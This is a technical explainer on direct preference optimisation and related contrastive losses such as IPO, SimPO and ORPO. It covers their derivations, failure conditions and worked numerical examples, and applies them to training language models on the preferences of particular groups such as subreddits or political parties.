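# Direct preference optimisation and related contrastive methods for training group-specific language models

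## Preference pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback and models for particular groups

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on people's choices between two responses. It is one of several contrastive methods, which learn from the difference between the response people preferred and the one they rejected. If all the choices come from one group, such as supporters of a political party or regular users of an online forum, training fits the model to that group's preferences.

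A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. For example, the prompt "Why did the Western Roman Empire fall?" might have one reply that runs to four paragraphs and cites a historian for each claim, and another that is a single lively paragraph without sources. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) point out in *ComPO* that the Reddit forum, or subreddit, r/AskHistorians expects detailed academic answers with citations, while r/History enforces no such rule. Members of r/AskHistorians would presumably choose the long reply, and readers of r/History might well choose the short one. The two forums would then produce preference pairs with the same text but the marks reversed.

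The same reversal occurs over values. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built pairs from American Democrats' and Republicans' answers to Pew Research Center surveys. They kept the 939 training questions on which the two parties' most common answers differed and made 28,170 pairs for each party. Both sets used the same questions but swapped the chosen and rejected stances, so most of the difference between the resulting models comes from which stance was marked as chosen.

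### What imitation leaves out

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 make a response with probability 0.01. Such products soon become tiny, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which gives a log-probability of about −4.6 in this example. Each further token usually makes the total more negative, which puts long responses at a disadvantage. Some methods therefore divide by the number of tokens, as Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) do in *ORPO*, which gives about −1.5 per token in the example. The model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, is called the policy.

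Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the policy to imitate example responses by adjusting its weights to raise their log-probability. Given a preference pair, SFT uses only the chosen response.

That loses information. Probabilities at each step sum to one, so making the example's next token more likely must take probability from other tokens, but the SFT loss does not direct that fall towards the response that people disliked. The two responses in a pair also tend to resemble each other, since they answer the same prompt in much the same register, and training that makes one more likely can easily make the other more likely too. Hong and colleagues found this when they fine-tuned a model with 350 million parameters on only the chosen responses from HH-RLHF, a set of dialogues that the AI company Anthropic released with human preferences. The log-probability of the rejected responses rose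 alongside that of the chosen ones, and sometimes ended higher. This was a pilot on one small model, though the mechanism does not obviously depend on size. Training the r/AskHistorians model on footnoted answers could likewise make the breezy ones more likely, since both are about Rome.

### From pairs to scores

A pair records only which response won. To generalise from many pairs, most methods suppose that each response has a score, r, and that the gap between two scores fixes how often one response beats the other. The standard version is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

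P(y1 beats y2) = σ(r1 − r2), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose that among members of r/AskHistorians the footnoted reply scores 2 and the lively one scores 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.73, so the model predicts that the footnoted reply wins about 73 comparisons in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. On r/History the difference might be −1, and the footnoted reply would win about 27 comparisons in 100. A single set of scores fitted equally to both forums would put the difference at zero and predict 50 wins in 100, which is wrong for both forums.

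Fitting the scores means choosing the values that make the observed choices most probable. For each pair the loss is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). With a difference of 1 in favour of the footnoted reply, the loss is 0.31 when a rater picks it and 1.31 when a rater picks the other, so choices that contradict the current scores affect the fit most. The model assumes that all the responses to a prompt lie on a single scale, so it cannot represent a community whose majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

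### The three stages of RLHF and what they cost

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such scores to train a policy. The classic account is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. *CommunityBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models fit communities, still describes RLHF as the "canonical post-training paradigm" for making models follow instructions.

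They began with SFT. A team of about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good responses, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 training prompts. Writing is slow work for people, but the computing was light: 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters. (One petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10^15 operations a second.)

The second stage produced a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four responses gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so this method yields far more comparisons per response read than showing two responses at a time. The researchers then fitted the reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss. They chose a model with 6 billion parameters, partly to save computing and partly because training one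 with 175 billion could be unstable.

Reinforcement learning came last. The policy answered prompts from a further set of about 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm known as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changed the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers became more likely. No human labelled anything at this stage. PPO did not maximise the bare score, however. For a prompt x and a response y, the quantity to maximise was

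r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where π is the policy and π_ref the reference model, here the frozen model from the SFT stage. If training has made a response ten times as likely as it was under the reference model, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the response forfeits 0.23 of its score. The penalty is there because a reward model is only an approximation, fitted to a limited range of responses. Without a restraint, PPO can drive the policy towards odd text that the reward model happens to overrate.

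Training the 175-billion-parameter model with PPO took 60 petaflop/s-days, twelve times as much compute as SFT but under 2% of the 3,640 petaflop/s-days used to train GPT-3. The engineering is arguably a heavier burden than the compute, because PPO uses four networks (the policy, the reference model, the reward model, and a value function that estimates how much reward to expect) and must generate fresh responses throughout training. Ouyang and colleagues also found that PPO made the model worse on several public language benchmarks, and they recovered most of the loss by mixing in updates on GPT-3's original training text.

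The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They also preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with only 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full-sized GPT-3.

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) names two main difficulties with preference data today: the cost and complexity of collecting it, and the need for on-policy data, meaning judgements on responses from the model being trained. Both grow with the number of groups. Training a separate RLHF model for each of ten communities would require ten pools of raters, ten reward models and ten PPO runs. DPO removes the reward model and the PPO run by training the policy directly on the preference pairs, but people in each community still have to choose between responses.

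### What counts as a group

InstructGPT was, in a sense, a model for one group. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had fitted it to their own preferences and those of their contractors, who were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They also suggested training models that people could condition on particular groups' preferences or easily fine-tune to them.

*Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) defines a group as any collection of agents, which is broad enough to include a single invented persona. This section uses a narrower definition, in which a group is a set of people who share an attribute or meeting place and whose judgements a researcher pools to train or test a model. The attribute may be demographic (women, people on low incomes), cultural (people living in one country), political or professional. The meeting place is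 usually an online community such as a subreddit.

Pooling assumes that people inside a group agree more with one another than with outsiders, and the extent of that agreement has to be measured for each group. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, even though they were a small team with shared instructions. Ouyang and colleagues also split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose judgements were used in training. A gap of under three points gives little reason to train a separate model for each group. But these contractors were hired through the same channels and did the same paid job, so the result is weak evidence about Democrats and Republicans, or about two forums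 with opposite rules.

Researchers also decide who counts as a member of each group. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues counted independents who lean towards a party as members of it and dropped respondents with no lean, so none of their political models represents people in the middle. They put divorced, separated and widowed people into one group. Within each group, they took the most common survey answer as the chosen stance and treated every other answer as rejected, even if a large minority had given it. A model trained on such pairs learns the group's most common position but nothing about how its members disagree.

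People also belong to several groups at once. In *CommunityBench*, religion was the most useful identity for predicting a person's answers about citizenship, while social status was the most useful for answers about the role of government. A profile that combined the identities predicted answers best. A model for Catholics or for graduates may therefore fit that group well on some prompts and add little on others.

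### Three ways to serve several groups

The most direct approach is to give each group its own model. Copying and retraining every weight would be wasteful, so most researchers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters. The base model stays frozen, and training changes only two thin matrices, whose product is added to a large weight matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter adds two matrices of 4,096 by 16, or about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the original. An operator can store one base model with many adapters and load the one for the user's group.

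Zhao, Xiao and colleagues trained 104 rank-16 adapters, covering 13 American demographic and political groups on four base models, once by SFT and once by DPO. Each adapter took less than three hours to train on one GPU. Zhao, Dang and Grover had argued in 2023 that fitting a model to each group separately could demand prohibitive amounts of both data and computing. The concern about computing now looks weak, at least for models of under 10 billion parameters, but the concern about data has held up better. Each group needed between 13,500 and 28,170 pairs. A language model wrote the responses, and old survey answers, rather than a panel of raters, determined which to mark as chosen, so this method is not available for groups that no pollster has surveyed.

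*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) tests OpinionGPT, a set of LoRA adapters for demographic groups. Each adapter is trained on text from subreddits where people of that group answer questions.

Separate adapters share only the base model, so a group with few pairs gains nothing from other groups' data. A group-conditioned model avoids this because it is a single model that receives the group's identity as part of its input. Kumar and colleagues put the subreddit's name in front of the prompt during both SFT and DPO, and trained one model on many communities within a field such as politics or finance. The model can learn once what r/AskHistorians and r/History have in common, and the name has to account only for their differences. However, all the groups compete for the same weights, and the model needs to be given the right name.

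*CuMA* (2026), a hybrid method for cultural groups, attaches eight LoRA adapters to a frozen model and trains a router that takes a description of the user's demographic profile as input. The router selects two of the eight adapters for each token. Similar profiles can share adapters, and no one has to assign the adapters in advance.

Both approaches take the list of groups as given. A third approach infers the groups from data, by clustering people or communities with similar writing or choices and then training on the clusters. In *RedditPersona* (2026), a framework for adapting models to Reddit communities, clusters based on content were the tightest, but adapters trained on subreddit labels were the most recognisable. A classifier guessing which of ten communities a text imitated scored 0.262 on them, about 2.6 times chance. This is some evidence for keeping the boundaries people drew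 themselves. These adapters learned from community text, though, and clusters built from preference pairs might behave differently.

Developers can train an adapter, a conditioned model or a model for an inferred cluster with SFT, RLHF, DPO or a related contrastive method. Choosing well requires knowing how the contrastive losses turn a pair into a change of weights, and how much the model learns from the rejected response beyond what it would learn by imitating the chosen one. It also requires knowing when optimising directly on a group's pairs gives that group a better model than reinforcement learning would.

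## Theory: how direct preference optimisation turns pairs into a training loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives a formula for the optimal policy in the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF. It then uses that formula to rewrite the reward model's loss as a loss on the policy.

### The policy that RLHF searches for

Averaged over many prompts and responses, the quantity that PPO maximises is

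E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

As before, r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model. E is the average over prompts and over responses that the policy itself writes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over those same responses. It is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. β sets how heavily the objective penalises this divergence.

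Dividing by β and reversing the sign turns this into a minimisation, of the average of

log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − r(x, y)/β.

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms merge into the logarithm of a single fraction, with π on top and π_ref × exp(r/β) underneath. The lower part is almost a probability distribution over responses, except that it does not sum to one. Let Z(x) be its sum over every possible response to x. Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper distribution:

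π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x), averaged over prompts. Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*, which is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and the results rescaled to sum to one.

Suppose that the reference model can give only three replies to the question about Rome: the footnoted one with probability 0.2, the lively one with 0.4 and an irrelevant one with 0.4. Let their rewards on r/AskHistorians be 2, 1 and 0, and let β be 1. The multipliers are then 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 1.48, 1.09 and 0.40, which sum to a Z of 2.97. Dividing each product by Z gives new probabilities of 0.50, 0.37 and 0.13. With β at 0.1, the multipliers would be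 e^20, e^10 and 1, and the footnoted reply would have a probability above 99.9%.

Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because Z is a sum over all possible replies. A reply of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10^470 forms.

### Solving for the reward

Rafailov and colleagues got rid of Z by turning the formula round. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of its own best policy:

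r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

In the example, the footnoted reply gets a reward of log (0.50/0.2) + log 2.97 = 0.91 + 1.09 = 2, as expected. The lively reply gets −0.09 + 1.09 = 1. The Z term is 1.09 for both replies because Z depends on the prompt, not the response. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z term cancels and leaves 0.91 − (−0.09) = 1.

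The last step is to replace π* with π_θ, the policy in training, where θ stands for its weights. Writing y_w for the chosen response (the winner) and y_l for the rejected one (the loser), the loss is

L = −E log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

The average now runs over the preference pairs in the dataset. The loss is the same as the reward model's loss in RLHF, except that β log [π_θ / π_ref] replaces the score. This expression is called the implicit reward, hence the paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Computing the loss for a pair requires four log-probabilities, one for each response under each model, and no sampling.

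Dropping Z loses nothing in principle, because adding a constant to the rewards of all the responses to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding such a constant for each prompt can put any reward function in the form β log [π / π_ref] for some policy π.

### How one pair changes the weights

Training changes the weights a little at a time, in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For one pair, that direction is

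β σ(r̂_l − r̂_w) × [∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x)],

where r̂_w and r̂_l are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, and ∇ marks the change in weights that raises a quantity fastest. The bracket raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front sets the size of the push. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, every implicit reward is zero, and the σ term is 0.5 for every pair. If the implicit reward puts the rejected response ahead by 1, the term rises to 0.73. If it puts the chosen response ahead by 1, the term is 0.27, and with a lead of 5 it is under 0.01. The hardest push thus goes to pairs that the model ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

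The subtraction in the bracket also explains why the contrast between the replies matters. If both replies open with the same ten words, those words contribute identical terms to the two gradients, and the terms cancel exactly. SFT on the chosen reply would also have trained the model to make that opening more likely. Where the replies are similar but not identical, the terms partly cancel. The remaining gradient mostly reflects whatever sets the chosen reply apart, which could be its citations or merely its length.

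### A worked example

In this example, β is 0.1 and r/AskHistorians prefers the footnoted reply to the lively one. Before training, the footnoted reply has a log-probability of −50 and the lively reply −52. The table shows this starting point and two possible results of training.

| | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Implicit rewards | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −50 | −52 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
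| Result A | −48 | −60 | 0.2 and −0.8 | 1.0 | 0.313 |
| Result B | −55 | −67 | −0.5 and −1.5 | 1.0 | 0.313 |

The starting loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693 for every pair, because training has not yet changed the model. In result A, the chosen log-probability has risen by 2, making the chosen reply about seven times as likely as before, and the rejected log-probability has fallen by 8. Multiplying these changes by β gives implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.8, so the margin is 1.0 and the loss is −log σ(1.0) = 0.313.

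In result B both log-probabilities have fallen, the chosen reply's by 5 and the rejected reply's by 15. The margin and loss are again 1.0 and 0.313, but the model is now about 148 times less likely to write the reply the forum preferred. The probability the two replies lost has gone to other text, which the pair contains no information about.

The loss depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, so adding the same constant to both leaves it unchanged. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes this problem as one equation with two unknowns, and *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) calls it "likelihood underdetermination". Once the margin is large, the σ term in the gradient is close to zero, so the loss also does almost nothing to restore a chosen response that has become unlikely. Experiments have repeatedly found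 falls in the chosen response's probability like the one in result B, which researchers call likelihood displacement.

A fall in the chosen response's probability is not always harmful. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, consider three responses that lie along a line, so that the middle one shares features with both of the others. Suppose that the best response is at one end and that the pairs compare only the middle response with the worst. Learning to prefer the middle one then pushes the model towards the best. From equal thirds, the probabilities might move to 0.67 for the best response, 0.24 for the middle and 0.09 for the worst, so the chosen response loses probability to a better one. This depends on whether continuing in the direction from the rejected response to the chosen one leads to responses that people like.

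A low loss does give a weaker guarantee about accuracy, meaning how often the policy has shifted the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, relative to the reference model, towards the response people prefer. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that this accuracy falls short of the best achievable by at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss. An excess of 0.02 therefore allows a shortfall of up to 20 percentage points. Both results in the table count as successes on this measure.

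### If preferences do not fit one scale

Rafailov and colleagues present DPO as optimising the same objective as RLHF. Their proof relies on idealised conditions, the most familiar being that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

Under that model, the log-odds of one response beating another equal the difference between their scores. For any three responses, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must therefore sum to zero, so the model cannot fit a cycle. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (2025) shows that if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, the three score differences must be equal and sum to zero. The model therefore predicts 50% for each pair.

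Preferences can violate Bradley–Terry even without a cycle. Suppose a forum prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, each a log-odds of 1. Bradley–Terry then requires a log-odds of 2 for A over C, or 88%. If the forum in fact prefers A to C only 73% of the time, the majority preferences still give the order A, B, C, but no set of scores fits all three percentages. Wills and colleagues square the gap between the actual and required log-odds and average it over triples of responses. Under some extra conditions on how extreme the preferences are, the loss that DPO cannot remove grows with this average, and a larger network does not reduce it.

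This failure gives no reason to favour RLHF, whose reward model normally uses the same Bradley–Terry loss and meets the same obstacle.

### If the policy cannot express the optimum

The derivation assumes that training can set the policy's probability for every response independently. A neural network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so changing one probability changes others. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) analyse this case in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. An estimator is misspecified when the truth lies outside the set of answers it can give. The paper shows that DPO settles on the implicit reward closest to the true reward among those its policy class can express, weighting each pair of responses by the number of times the dataset compares them.

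Their example has three responses, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with one adjustable number, θ. The responses' probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, respectively. At θ = 0 all three are equally likely and the average reward is 2. Raising θ makes the first response more likely relative to the third, but makes the second, which has the highest reward, less likely. No value of θ can make both more likely than the third.

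Suppose nearly all the data compare the first response with the third. People prefer the first, so DPO raises θ. With β at 10, θ ends near 0.1, the probability of the best response falls from 33.3% to 30.1%, and the average reward drops to about 1.97. The analysis assumes unlimited comparisons that follow Bradley–Terry exactly, so neither noise nor a shortage of data explains the failure. Poor optimisation does not explain it either. If most of the data had compared the first response with the second, DPO would have lowered θ and improved the policy.

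RLHF with an accurate reward model would lower θ to about −0.05 regardless of which pairs were common, because it averages reward over the policy's own outputs rather than over the responses compared in the dataset. The example is tiny, and the proofs apply when β is large enough to keep the policy close to the reference model. Still, the same problem could arise with group data, because the number of comparisons of each kind on a forum depends on what members post and vote on, and a small adapter limits the policy more than full training would. Experiments are needed to measure the size of the effect in practice.

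Reward models have limits of their own, so the comparison can go the other way. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and judge each method by true reward minus the KL penalty:

- If the reward model can express the true reward and the policy can express the optimum, RLHF and DPO do equally well.
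- If only the policy falls short, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and in some cases better. Collecting fresh pairs from the model during training does not necessarily close the gap.
- If only the reward model falls short, DPO does at least as well, since it never passes through the faulty reward model.
- If both fall short, either method can win.

The policy arguably has a harder task than the reward model, which only has to score a finished response. The policy must choose each token based on how well responses that begin that way tend to score, which depends on the reference model as well as the reward. This may be why InstructGPT's reward model could be so much smaller than its policy.

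With limited data, the difference matters even when both models are expressive enough. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which only k of d features affect the reward. With n preference pairs, DPO's error shrinks in proportion to d/n, while a reward model that exploits the sparsity has an error of about k log d / n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, these are 1,000/n and 69/n, ignoring constants. The better rate needs an estimator restricted to k features, and their guarantee for a computationally efficient version is weaker. Still, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) also starts from the observation that implicit rewards often generalise worse than those of separate reward models.

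### If the pairs miss relevant responses

A dataset covers a response if its pairs include it or could have included it. DPO applies its restraint only to responses in the dataset, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF applies to whatever the policy generates during training.

Song and colleagues demonstrate the difference with three responses, of which the reference model produces only the first two. Suppose that DPO estimates the rewards of those two, and both estimates are too low by 0.01. With β at 0.1, each probability is then e^(−0.1), or about 90%, of what it should be. The missing 10% goes to the third response, which nobody has judged, and the KL divergence from the reference model becomes infinite. A real language model gives every string some probability, so its divergence would be large rather than infinite, but a tiny error in reward would still shift a sizeable share of probability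 to unjudged text.

Unlimited comparisons of the same responses would not fix this. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) assumes an infinite dataset and finds that the DPO solution can still be arbitrary for responses outside it. Song and colleagues point out that DPO is equivalent to RLHF only if the implicit reward is right for every response, but a model trained on examples can at best be right on average over responses like those it has seen. They prove that RLHF needs coverage only of policies near the reference model, provided the learned rewards are accurate on average and bounded in size. DPO needs coverage of every policy it might reach. Even that is not enough when the policy class is too limited, as in Gopalan and colleagues' example, where the reference model gives all three responses equal probability.

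### If the reference model starts on the wrong side

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a condition on the reference model. With β at 0.1 and a pair whose true rewards differ by 1, the optimal policy raises the log-probability of the chosen response, relative to the rejected one, by 1/0.1 = 10. If the chosen response's log-probability is 15 lower than the rejected one's under the reference model, it is still 5 lower under the optimal policy. DPO can therefore reduce the loss from 0.693 to 0.313 while the policy is still about 148 times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one.

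Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives if and only if the RLHF optimum favours the chosen response in every pair. The "only if" is hard to reconcile with the derivation, which uses only reward differences and holds whichever response the optimum favours. They accept that RLHF itself would leave the rejected response ahead in pairs where their condition fails. Their practical warning still holds. A falling loss shows that the policy has moved towards people's choices, but the policy may still favour the rejected responses.

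### When all the pairs come from one group

If every pair records a choice by members of one group, the implicit reward becomes an estimate of that group's reward. It remains relative to the reference model, and the constant for each prompt remains unknown. In the ideal case, the policy for a group g is

π_g(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r_g(x, y)/β),

where ∝ means "proportional to" and r_g is the group's reward.

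The reference model therefore affects every group's policy, and two groups with equally strong but opposite preferences can get models that favour their preferred replies by different amounts. Suppose that the reference model favours the lively reply about Rome by 4 in log-probability. Members of r/AskHistorians prefer the footnoted reply by a reward difference of 1, and readers of r/History prefer the lively one by the same amount. With β at 0.1, training shifts the log-probability difference between the replies by 10 towards each group's preferred reply. The r/AskHistorians model then favours the footnoted reply by 6, and the r/History model favours the lively one by 14.

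Comparing the two models cancels out the reference model. The gap between them is 6 − (−14) = 20, and multiplying by β gives 2, which is the gap between the forums' reward differences. This works only if both models start from the same reference and use the same β. When no suitable SFT model exists, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the chosen responses. If a researcher does this separately for each group, the groups have different reference models and their implicit rewards are no longer directly comparable.

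*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) notes that both RLHF and DPO assume one reward function for the whole population. A single group may fit this assumption better than a mixture of groups, but the estimated reward still reflects the group's pooled choices. A reward difference of 1 could mean that every member picks the footnoted reply 73% of the time, or that 73% of members always pick it and the rest never do. Without rater identities, the preference pairs cannot distinguish these two cases.

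Even this reading holds only if the pairs record individual choices. If 73% of the choices in the dataset favour the footnoted reply, the average loss is lowest at a margin of 1. If a researcher instead marks the group's most common answer as chosen in every pair, as Zhao, Xiao and colleagues did for Democrats and Republicans, the loss keeps falling however large the margin grows. The final margin then depends on when training stops and what the network can express, not on how widely the group holds the view.

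Restricting the data to one group does not help satisfy the other conditions, and it usually leaves fewer pairs, which makes gaps in coverage more likely. Having fewer pairs also makes the finite-data result of Shi and colleagues more relevant. If a small group's preferences depend on a few simple features, such as whether a reply cites its sources, a separate reward model might learn them from fewer pairs than DPO would need.

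## Theory: how the related losses differ

DPO requires every judgement to compare two responses to the same prompt, and it requires a reference model throughout training. A small group may struggle to meet these requirements. The loss also sets no limit on the margin when all the judgements on a pair agree. Most of the related losses address at least one of these limitations. Their effects are easiest to see on result A from the worked example, where training raises the chosen log-probability from −50 to −48 and lowers the rejected one from −52 to −60.

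Two contrastive losses appeared shortly before DPO in 2023. RRHF, by Zheng Yuan and colleagues, ranks several responses by their average log-probability per token and adds a penalty wherever a worse response scores above a better one. It also imitates the best response. The contrastive part of SLiC-HF, by Yao Zhao and colleagues, is

max(0, δ − log π_θ(y_w | x) + log π_θ(y_l | x)),

as Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) set it out in *KTO*. This is zero once the chosen response leads by δ. If δ is 1, the example pair gives no contrastive training at all, because the chosen response leads by 2 from the start. DPO measures change from the reference model instead, so it learns from every pair at the start.

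### IPO: a target for the gap

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, attribute the unlimited growth of DPO's margins to the log-odds scale. On that scale, raising a response's chance of winning from 98% to 99% counts for more (0.70) than raising it from 50% to 60% (0.41), and a 100% chance has an infinite value. A small sample of judgements can easily be unanimous. If 80% of a forum's members prefer one reply, three members picked at random will all choose it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). When they do, the Bradley–Terry model fits an infinite reward difference, and the optimal policy never writes the other reply, whatever the value of β. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF suffers less from this problem because the scores reward models give in practice are far from infinite.

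Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the probability of winning itself, minus a KL penalty with weight τ. For one pair, the loss is

( log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] − 1/(2τ) )².

The gap between the two logarithms is DPO's margin divided by β. IPO's target for this gap is 1/(2τ), which is 5 when τ is 0.1. (*From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a 2026 theoretical overview, gives the target as 1, which is correct only when τ = 0.5.) In result A the gap is 2 − (−8) = 10, so the loss is (10 − 5)² = 25, the same as before training, when the gap was 0. Further IPO training on this pair would narrow the gap to 5, whereas DPO would keep widening it.

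The evidence in the IPO paper comes from toy problems with a few possible responses and no language model. In one problem, the data contained a single comparison for each pair of responses, with A preferred to B and C, and B preferred to C. DPO pushed the probability of A towards 1 at every regularisation strength τ, while IPO stayed near the uniform reference policy when τ was large.

A target helps when every pair records only a group's majority view, as in the pairs that Zhao, Xiao and colleagues built from party surveys, but it does not recover how divided the group was. If 73% of members prefer one reply and the dataset keeps their individual votes, the gap with the lowest IPO loss is (2 × 0.73 − 1)/(2τ), or 2.3 with τ at 0.1. If the dataset instead marks the majority's choice in every pair, that gap is 5, the same as for a unanimous group.

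IPO's target is also relative to the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a policy can reach zero IPO loss and still favour the rejected response, if the reference model favoured it by more than 1/(2τ). If the reference model favoured the rejected response by 15, training would reduce that lead to 10 and stop there. IPO does not prevent likelihood displacement either. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls the ratio between the two responses' probabilities but not how far each one moves from the reference model. Result B, in which both responses become less likely, has the same gap of 10 and the same loss of 25.

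### SimPO and ORPO: training without a reference model

Meng, Xia and Chen introduced simple preference optimisation (SimPO) in 2024. They wanted the score in training to match the probabilities from which the finished model writes, which do not involve a reference model. They also wanted to stop a response's length from distorting its score. The loss is

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l | x) − γ ),

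where |y| is the number of tokens in a response and γ is the lead that the chosen response should reach.

Suppose the chosen response has 25 tokens and the rejected one 30. In result A their average log-probabilities per token are nearly equal, at −48/25 = −1.92 and −60/30 = −2.00. With β at 2 and γ at 0.5, the quantity inside σ is −3.84 + 4.00 − 0.5 = −0.34, and the loss is 0.88. Training has reduced the loss from 1.34, but the chosen response leads by only 0.16 after scaling by β, and the target is 0.5. Much of the 12-point gap in total log-probability came from the rejected response's five extra tokens.

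Dropping the reference model saves memory and computation, but it also removes the part of the loss that keeps the policy near the SFT model. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, note that SimPO behaves as if its reference model gave every response equal probability. Only the starting weights, a low learning rate and a short training run then keep the policy close to the SFT model, and these could be weak restraints when the training data is a few hundred pairs from one forum.

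Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) goes further and removes the separate SFT stage. Hong and colleagues designed it after finding that SFT on chosen responses also made rejected ones more likely. It adds a contrast to the imitation loss:

−log p(y_w | x) − λ log σ( log [p(y_w | x) / (1 − p(y_w | x))] − log [p(y_l | x) / (1 − p(y_l | x))] ).

Here p is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, and p/(1 − p) is its odds. In result A, with the same lengths as before, p is 0.147 for the chosen response and 0.135 for the rejected one, so their log-odds differ by only 0.09. ORPO is mostly imitation when λ is low. With λ at 0.1, the imitation term pushes the chosen response up about 18 times as hard as the contrast does. With λ at 1, which gave Gorbatovski and colleagues their best one-stage results, it pushes less than twice as hard.

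### The link to noise-contrastive estimation

All these losses are contrastive because they raise one response's score relative to another's. DPO is also contrastive in a stricter sense, from noise-contrastive estimation, a statistical method that Michael Gutmann and Aapo Hyvärinen published in 2010. This method fits a probability model by training it to tell real data from artificial noise. Telling them apart depends on the ratio of each item's probability under the data to its probability under the noise, so the model can learn this ratio without summing over all possible items.

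*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO solves a problem of this kind. In the example of the three replies about Rome, with β at 1, someone might draw one reply from the ideal r/AskHistorians policy and one from the reference model, get the footnoted reply and the lively one, and forget which came from which. The probability of drawing the footnoted reply from the ideal policy and the lively one from the reference model is 0.498 × 0.4 = 0.199. The probability of the reverse is 0.366 × 0.2 = 0.073. The probability that the footnoted reply came from the ideal policy is therefore 0.199/0.272, or 73%, which equals the share of comparisons it should win under the Bradley–Terry model.

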